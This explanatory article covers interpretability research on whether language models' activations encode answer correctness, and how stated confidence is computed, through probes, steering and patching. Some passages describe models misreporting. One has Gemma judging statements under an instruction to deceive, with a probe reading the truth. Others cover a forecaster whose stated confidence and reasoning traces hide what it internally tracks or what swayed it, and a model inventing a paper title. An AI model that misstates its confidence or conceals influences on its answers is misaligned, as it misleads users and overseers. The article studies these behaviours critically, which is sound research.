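# How a language model's internal representations shape what users believe about its answers

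## From a model's internal state to a reader's judgement

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its answers to factual questions are fluent whether they are right or wrong. The network's internal numbers often differ enough between right and wrong answers for researchers to predict which ones are likely to be wrong. The reader never sees those numbers and has to decide how far to believe the answer. To do so, the reader can use only its wording, often a paragraph of reasons, and sometimes a percentage. Researchers examine the model's internal state with tools from interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks. They describe the reader's judgement mostly with vocabulary from the psychology of trust in automation, a field much older than language models.

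### One wrong answer in four stages

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. The model assigns C a probability of 0.46, picks it, and writes an explanation of why it is right. A reader who sees the question and the explanation, but not the 0.46, puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95.

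The path from the model's computation to the reader's decision has four stages. The first is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question, which may or may not carry information about whether C is right. The second is a cue, which can be a probability, a stated confidence ("90% sure"), a hedge ("I'm not sure, but") or an explanation. In the toy case a probability exists. Steyvers and colleagues obtain such figures by rescaling the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D to sum to one. But chat interfaces do not usually display the probability, so the explanation is the reader's only cue. The third stage is the estimate the reader forms from the cue, here 0.95. The fourth is the reader's decision to give C as the answer, look the matter up or choose something else.

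Information can be lost at any of these points. The activations may not distinguish this answer from a correct one, in which case no wording could warn the reader. Even if they do, the wording may not depend on that difference. When it does, the reader may still misjudge the wording, or may rightly doubt C but have no better answer. Each failure needs a different fix, and a single figure for the whole path, such as the gap between 0.46 and 0.95, is not enough to identify which one occurred. Steyvers and colleagues call this gap, when measured over many questions, the calibration gap.

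### Reading activations with a probe

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This example comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list at one layer and one token is called an activation. Because layers add to the list rather than replace it, information written early can survive to the last layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

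An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space along which some property, such as confidence, increases one way and decreases the other. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts laid out along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

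A linear probe is the simplest instrument for finding a direction. It computes one score from an activation $h$:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying each number in $h$ by its weight and adding the results. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that the score is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses a graded version of this target, the fraction of correct answers among 50 sampled for each question from open models of seven to eight billion parameters. The test of any probe is how well it predicts on questions that were not used to fit it.

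A good result on that test shows that the information is present in the activations and that a weighted sum can extract it. However, a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, one of the weaknesses that Belinkov (2021) identifies in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Researchers therefore run control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and check that the probe does much worse on those labels than on the real property (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

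A probe score cannot establish whether the model uses the information. A warning that appears when an answer is likely to be wrong is equally useful either way. But anyone who wants to explain why a model stated 90% confidence when its activations indicated a likely error, or to change the mechanism that causes this, needs to know whether the model used that information.

### Changing activations by steering and patching

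To find out what a model uses, researchers alter an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Steering adds a direction to the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ gives the direction of the change, $\alpha$ sets its size and sign, and the model continues its computation from $\tilde{h}$. The weights of a trained probe can serve as $v$. A common alternative is the difference between the average activations from two contrasting sets of runs. Miao and Ungar used runs in which the model stated high and low confidence, and obtained a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts accuracy. When they added the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on trivia questions, average stated confidence rose from 48% to 88% with $\alpha$ at 0.75 and fell to 18% with $\alpha$ at −0.75.

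Such a result is good evidence that the direction can influence the stated number, but weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at it. Barez and colleagues point out that one intervention may alter several features, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one task may not work on another.

Activation patching is a gentler intervention because it inserts a state that the model itself produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting a chosen activation with a saved one. If the output moves toward that of the first prompt, the copied activation carried the difference.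 In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After they copy in the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it answers "Paris". The same design works for confidence. A researcher can copy an activation from a run in which the model stated 90% into a run in which it stated 40%, and check whether the stated confidence rises.

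Suppose the first prompt produces the behaviour of interest and the second does not. Copying an activation from the first into the second shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two components carry the same information, disrupting one may change little, although both matter. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from one patch is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part. The choice of metric and the way a prompt is corrupted can also change the conclusions, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in models of up to six billion parameters. Some corruptions seemed to push the model into states unlike those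 that occur in normal use.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured, for one probe, the gap between the information present in a model's activations and the information the model uses. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive, while the probe read from its activations whether each statement was true. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features, the researchers ranked those features by how strongly the probe weighted them and again by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's output on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%,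 and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%. That the shared features had the larger effect therefore seems better established than the size of the difference, and the probe-only features also affected the output.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model makes no use of an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching some activations changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from certain activations, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

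### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can score confidence against the facts once it is expressed as a number. The same method works for a probability read from the model's output, a percentage the model states, a probe's score converted to a probability, or a reader's own estimate, so they can compare the stages.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence: of the answers given at 70%, about 70% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sums up the departures from this. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

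$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero is perfect. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve, which has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Take every pair made of one right answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence $c$, with half a point for a tie:

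$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

The function $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one.

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

| Model | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUC |
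|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% on five, 40% on the other five | 4 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.71 |

Model A overstates its accuracy by 30 points. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can learn only that four answers in ten are wrong from its confidence. Its 60% is no more help than Model A's 90% in judging a particular answer. Model C has the same ECE as Model B, but its confidence also helps a reader distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

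A model can also be poorly calibrated even though its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 95% on its six right answers and 90% on its four wrong ones, its AUC would be 1, but with all ten in a single bin its average confidence would be 93% against an accuracy of 60%. Few readers would notice the small difference in confidence that marks the errors. A simple rescaling could repair this model's confidence, but no rescaling could make Model A's or Model B's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

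How each study treats ties is worth checking when comparing results, because models that state confidence in round numbers produce many ties. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives ties no credit. Applied literally to the three models above, it would yield 0 for A and B and 0.5 for C.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Judging that an answer is right is different from deciding to use it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), make a similar distinction between trust and reliance for machines in general. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which trust encourages but does not determine, because time pressure, effort and confidence in one's own ability also affect it. For example, a person may trust a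 system but have no time to switch it on.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how finely it separates levels of capability, and its specificity, which is how closely it follows a particular function or moment. In the ten-question example, a reader who believed every answer at 60% would have well-calibrated trust but no resolution, the same defect as Model B.

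In everyday speech, people don't separate how likely they think an answer is to be right from whether they would act on it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put the figure at 70 to 80% for matters where the answer has to be correct. Higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be right, but they raise the level of confidence a sensible person would want before acting on it. Researchers who ask only "how much do you trust this?" cannot tell how much of the response reflects belief in the answer and how much reflects the stakes.

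Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. A reader who accepts all ten answers in the example relies appropriately six times. A reader who sees Model C's confidence could accept the answers marked 80% and reject those marked 40%. That reader would accept four right answers and one wrong one, and reject three wrong answers and two right ones, relying appropriately seven times. Under this rule, an AUC of 0.71 therefore yields one more appropriate decision in ten, but only if the reader acts on the difference in confidence.

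Rejecting a model's answer also helps only if the user can find a better one. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which used the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, participants gave the same answer as the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so even a well-founded doubt about the model's answer would have left them guessing among the other options.

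## What a model's activations encode about whether its answer is right

Researchers estimate whether a model's answer is right in four main ways. They check the probability the model gave the answer, ask the model to judge the answer, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a probe on its activations. All four depend on the activations, but only the probe reads them directly. The other three use the tokens the model produces and their probabilities, so they miss anything in the activations that doesn't affect the tokens or probabilities.

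### Answer probabilities and self-evaluation

At each step, a model turns its final activation into a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of an answer letter can serve as a confidence score, like the 0.46 for C in the toy question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested such scores on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because the model was biased against choosing that option.

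These were base models, trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model behave like an assistant, and found that those models' probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

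The probability is harder to use with free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right, but the probability is split between them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer, showed it the question again with that answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability of A "P(True)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mostly improved calibration, and did less to improve how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. When the largest model gave its own answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from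 smaller models, whose mistakes were presumably more obvious.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the chance that they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". Unlike P(True), it doesn't concern a particular answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. One obscure question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The largest model's P(IK) for this question rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, although training had not included any such articles. The training adjusted the whole model, not just an added readout, so P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than a probe could have found in the original activations.

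### Agreement across samples

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked the same question again. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, measures this variation. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer count as one, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

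where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$ (or their share of the probability). If four of five answers are "Paris" in various wordings and one is "Lyon", $H$ is 0.50. If all five disagree it is 1.61, and if all five agree it is zero.

Semantic entropy needs no labelled data, but it requires several generations per question and cannot flag a mistake that the model makes every time. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well semantic entropy separates true from false claims in longer texts by three open models, compared with the ordinary entropy of the token probabilities, which needs only one generation. The extra samples brought no consistent gain on this material. With five samples, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, while token entropy had 0.68, 0.61 and 0.66.

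### Probes for truth and for correctness

Early probing studies mostly tested whether activations differ between true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations as it read or generated a sentence. On a test set in which half the sentences were true, the classifier was right 71 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that activations on true and false statements have a linear structure, so a direction in activation space can separate the two. *Truth is Universal* (2024) calls the evidence for a linear representation of truthfulness compelling.

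Researchers train these truth probes on statements they supply, and correctness probes on the model's own answers. The two kinds of probe can give different results, because a model may process "Canberra is the capital of Australia" differently when it reads the sentence than when it generates the city's name.

By 2026 there was little doubt that a model's activations carry a signal about whether its answer is right, and researchers had proposed many increasingly elaborate methods for extracting it. Srey and colleagues tested 19 of these methods under matched conditions, on five open models of four to twelve billion parameters and seven question-answering datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes were hard to beat. A probe on the final layer's activation at the last token had an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for a probe given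 only the model's highest token probabilities, averaged over the answer. Most of the benefit from training data came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Calibration was much weaker, with an average ECE of 0.22 for the last-token probe.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active on names it does not recognise. Steering with these features could make the chat version decline questions about well-known entities, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

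Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default when it gets a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write, probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress declining even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

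Here, though, the model uses familiarity with a name, which is only loosely related to whether a particular answer about that name is right.

### A correctness probe on a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a correctness probe with stated confidence on questions about news events. The model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis built from Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained a question, such as where a court hearing would take place, and usually five news articles. The model wrote a reasoning trace, a short answer and a probability that the answer was right. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 302 questions, for a total of 3,020 runs, and used another language model to check the answers against what had happened.

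Their probe reads layer 21 of 36. It takes the activations at all $N$ tokens up to the end of the reasoning trace, stacked in a matrix $X$, and condenses them into

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

The matrices $L$ and $R$, which the researchers fit along with the rest of the probe, reduce each activation to a few numbers. The product records which of these numbers tend to be large together across the trace. A weighted sum of its entries gives the estimated probability that the answer is right.

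The probe's probabilities were, on average, about half as far from the true success rates as the model's stated confidence (ECE of 0.044 against 0.093), but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.756 against 0.758). Someone deciding which forecasts to double-check would therefore have done as well with the model's stated confidence. Most of the error in stated confidence was at the top of the scale, where forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

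This comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage a little, because Sarfati and colleagues tried three kinds of probe at every layer and at seven points in the trace, and appear to have chosen the best combination by its scores on the same 3,020 rollouts. The probe was still better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories.

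They also fitted probes to two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and to two versions of Qwen3-8B solving competition mathematics. One Qwen version had extra training meant to make its stated confidence accurate. For mathematics, the table gives the best alternative to the probe on each measure.

| Model and task | Alternative to the probe | AUC, probe / alternative | ECE, probe / alternative |
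|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.756 / 0.758 | 0.044 / 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.768 / 0.669 | 0.054 / 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.783 / 0.691 | 0.102 / 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probabilities (rescaled for ECE) | 0.894 / 0.752 | 0.083 / 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B with confidence training, mathematics | Token probabilities for AUC, rescaled stated confidence for ECE | 0.929 / 0.865 | 0.143 / 0.125 |

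The probe also discriminates better on four of the five rows. The GLM results need some care because the reasoning traces often contained a draft answer or a probability that the probe could pick up. Without those rollouts, the probe's AUC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

In another experiment, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning trace changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector on this basis, which seems too strong, because the stated probability also shows that something has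 changed and neither identifies the article responsible. The reasoning trace also failed to reflect an article's influence much less often when the researchers added a fabricated article instead. The model was swayed by the article and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and was swayed without mentioning it on 2.5%.

Much of the forecast seems to be settled before the reasoning starts. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence as when it reasoned. They also computed the entropy of the probabilities of the leading candidate answers at that point, which is similar to semantic entropy but doesn't require repeated sampling. The model went on to answer correctly on 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third and 13% of those in the highest-entropy third.

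### What a probe learns from its labels

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", meaning that the model knows how likely it is to be wrong but doesn't say so. A successful probe doesn't establish that the model knows this, because the researchers, not the model, label which answers are correct. The probe could be detecting errors that the model doesn't know about, as a blood test can reveal an illness that the patient is unaware of.

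In the main forecasting result, the probe was fitted to the outcomes of past forecasts, so it learned how often forecasts of each kind succeed, which is what good calibration requires. A simple correction fitted to the same outcomes, one that turned a stated 93% into 70% and a stated 75% into 44%, would also have lowered the ECE of stated confidence without changing its AUC. Sarfati and colleagues did not try this on the forecasts, but they did on the mathematics, where rescaled stated confidence from the model with confidence training had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. Since the forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, there is little sign that its activations held information about which answers were wrong that was missing from its stated confidence. GLM-4.5-Air is a better example of such missing information, because no rescaling could have closed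 the gap in AUC between its stated confidence and the probe.

Labels alone cannot produce a good score. When Sarfati and colleagues trained their mathematics probes on random labels, the probes did no better than chance on new problems. Something in the activations therefore correlates with whether the answer is right.

Label quality also matters, because a probe trained on labels with errors would learn the errors along with the facts. Srey and colleagues compared automatic labels with a human annotator's on science questions. A common measure of word overlap matched the annotator on 55% of answers, and a language-model judge matched on 94%. Even a good judge can fail on different material. The judge they used for short answers marked every claim in a sample about books as true, so they switched to another for longer texts.

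### Reading the answer or the difficulty of the question

A probe could predict errors fairly well just by recognising questions that are hard for every model, without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They compared each model's P(IK), its predicted probability that it knows the answer, on trivia questions that only one of the two got right, so that general difficulty could not explain a difference. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only Model B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only Model A got right. Each model's predictions therefore reflected what that model knew, but the gap was only about six percentage points.

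They then trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A did, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted Model A's successes equally well, with an AUC of 0.863.

The forecasting study provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUC of about 0.76, the same as the final probe. At that point all ten rollouts of a question have identical activations, so the probe can rank questions but can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. It may partly be detecting a property of the prompt, such as whether the articles mention the correct answer. The forecaster was right on 86 to 94% of questions when they did, and on roughly 30% when they did not.

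Srey and colleagues had Qwen3-4B read claims written by the larger Qwen3-8B, and applied probes to Qwen3-4B's activations. The best probe had an average AUC of 0.69, the same as the best probe on Qwen3-8B itself. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, the figure fell to 0.64, so the result depends on which model reads the claims. But if probes work as well on another model that has only read the text, the signal is hardly knowledge that only Qwen3-8B has. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is similarly sceptical, concluding that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness".

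A warning based on a question's difficulty may work well for a user deciding which answers to check. It helps less when the user is choosing between two conflicting answers to the same question, since both would get the same warning.

### Probes on new tasks

If models have a single internal marker for "this answer is wrong", a probe trained on trivia should also work on other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues got mixed results with P(IK). After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programs and passages together raised the AUC for school mathematics to 0.75, even though this training included no school mathematics problems. Calibration suffered more than discrimination,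 and on the passages the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

Srey and colleagues tested how well probes that leave the model unchanged transfer between datasets. They grouped their datasets into open, yes/no and multiple-choice questions, then tested each probe on other datasets in its own group and on the other two groups. These are average AUCs for Qwen3-8B.

| What the probe reads | New dataset, same kind of question | New kind of question |
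|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation in the final layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Share of attention on the prompt rather than on the generated text | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Spread of activations across layers, with token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The probes that did best on familiar data lost most of their advantage when the kind of question changed. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw activations and attention also encode features of the task, and that probes learn to rely on them. The measure of spread across layers is less prone to this because it reduces the activations to a few numbers. It is not a general solution, however, since on Gemma-3-12B the ranking of the individual measures changed considerably and none was best throughout. More powerful probes generally transferred worse.

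Ordinary chat answers resemble quiz answers even less. To approximate them, Srey and colleagues asked three models to write texts about 500 people, places, works and events, and had another model split the texts into single factual claims. They then used probes trained on about 7,000 short quiz answers to judge the claims. Probes that read the last token's activation had average AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.59. The version based on spread across layers reached 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, 0.59 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B. Token entropy, which requires no training, did about as well.

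Labelled examples improve a probe mainly on claims of the same kind. With 256 labelled claims from biographies, a last-token probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set of biographies. Its average AUC was 0.62 on the remaining eight sets, which included a second set of biographies prompted slightly differently. A developer who wanted to warn users about likely errors would therefore need to test the probe on the kinds of answers those users receive, rather than rely on a benchmark score.

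## How a model computes the confidence it states

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model writes a rating, such as "90%" or "almost certain". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models compute that rating, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. All six authors disclose that they work for Google DeepMind, which leads Gemma's development.

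Researchers tested two hypotheses about how a model computes the confidence it states. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, using the question and the answer. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it later when prompted for its confidence.

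### Before and after the request

The experiments rely on how information moves through a language model. A mechanism called attention lets each token take in information only from earlier tokens, so the activations at a token cannot reflect anything that comes after that token in the text.

Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given in an earlier run, a newline, and a request to rate confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the newline, the model had processed the answer but not the request. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the final colon was the reporting position, where the model turned its activation into the rating it wrote next.

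If the model computes its confidence only when it reports it, the newline should hold no representation of confidence, and steering there should not change the rating. If the model stores its confidence in advance, steering at the newline should change the rating, and should work at earlier layers than steering at the reporting position does.

Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its confidence ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12.

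The prompt in these experiments opened by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before. That line doesn't mention confidence, but it may encourage the model to evaluate the answer, and an ordinary chat has no such line. A confidence state at the newline would show that the model evaluates an answer before anyone asks for a rating, but it would be weaker evidence that the model does so whenever it answers a question.

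### Changing the activation at the newline

Kumaran and colleagues computed a steering direction by taking the model's average activation on 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings and subtracting its average on 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added the direction, or its opposite, to the model's activations at one token and one layer at a time.

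The researchers used patching to test whether the activation at the newline is enough to produce a confidence rating. They first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, so the model could not evaluate its answer. On questions where it had stated high confidence, its rating fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer.

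The researchers used noising to test whether the activation is necessary. They did not change the answer, but replaced one activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials.

In the swap experiment, the researchers took an activation from one question and inserted it into the model's processing of another. Any foreign activation might disrupt the model, so they compared swaps between questions where the model's confidence differed with swaps between questions where it was similar.

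| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Reporting position | Token after the newline (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Ratings rose or fell, most at layers 21–25 | Ratings rose or fell, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24.3% of lost confidence restored at layer 25 | Nearly all restored in late layers | None restored |
| Noising | Partial disruption, strongest at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 | No effect |
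| Swap | Ratings moved toward the donor's, most at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers | No effect |

The steering result at the newline contradicts the just-in-time hypothesis, and the order of the layers is consistent with confidence information moving from the newline to the reporting position. Probes could also read confidence from the control token's activations, but changing those activations did not affect the rating.

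Patching at the newline restored only about a quarter of the lost confidence. Kumaran and colleagues expected a partial recovery, because they restored one activation at one layer while the corrupted answer still affected all the other tokens and layers. They accept that other mechanisms contribute, but call cached retrieval the dominant one. The patching result isn't enough to show that, since a minor mechanism could also account for a quarter. The near-complete recovery at the reporting position is less informative than it looks, because the model produces the rating directly from that activation.

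The swap experiment was meant to show that the newline holds confidence and not just the content of the answer. It shows that the activation there carries information that varies with the donor's confidence. This information could be a finished confidence estimate or an input to one, such as a sign that the name in the answer is unfamiliar, which later layers convert into a low rating.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their changes had simply disrupted the model. They report that the changes stayed within the natural variation between trials, but at the stronger steering setting, cosine similarity to the original activation was 0.992 to 0.994, slightly below the normal range, which starts at 0.998. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because equally large changes at the control token had no effect on the ratings.

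### How confidence reaches the reporting position

The researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how information reaches the confidence rating. When they stopped the reporting position from attending to the question and answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of trials. Blocking attention to the control token had the same effect, so the reporting position does not seem to compute confidence by attending back to the answer.

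Blocking the reporting position's attention to the newline also made no difference, which the cached-retrieval hypothesis did not obviously predict. The information may have passed through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between the two positions, so the researchers wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the reporting position's attention to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, again compared with about 10% for the control, and the effect was strongest at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, at layers 22–28. Information about confidence therefore appears to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the reporting position.

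The researchers ran a further test with the long prompt to estimate how much information about the answer reaches the rating through the newline. When they prevented all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% still changed, so the newline is an important route but does not carry all the information the rating depends on.

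These results are evidence against one version of just-in-time computation, in which the reporting position itself attends to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they rule out just-in-time computation in general. But the instruction tokens come after the newline and can also attend to the answer, so the model could do some of the evaluation at those tokens, once it has started to process the request.

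### Other prompts and models

The main pattern also appeared in Gemma when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and when the questions came from mathematics or multiple-choice exams. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, patching, noising and swapping had comparable effects, but steering had a weaker effect. The attention-blocking results all come from Gemma.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline changed its ratings, but noising there had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the trace, increasing toward the end to about the same level as at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the reporting position can get this information directly from the trace when the newline is disrupted. If so, the newline is sufficient to influence this model's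 rating but not necessary for it. Magistral also gave "Almost certain" for about 92% of its answers, which left few low-confidence cases to study.

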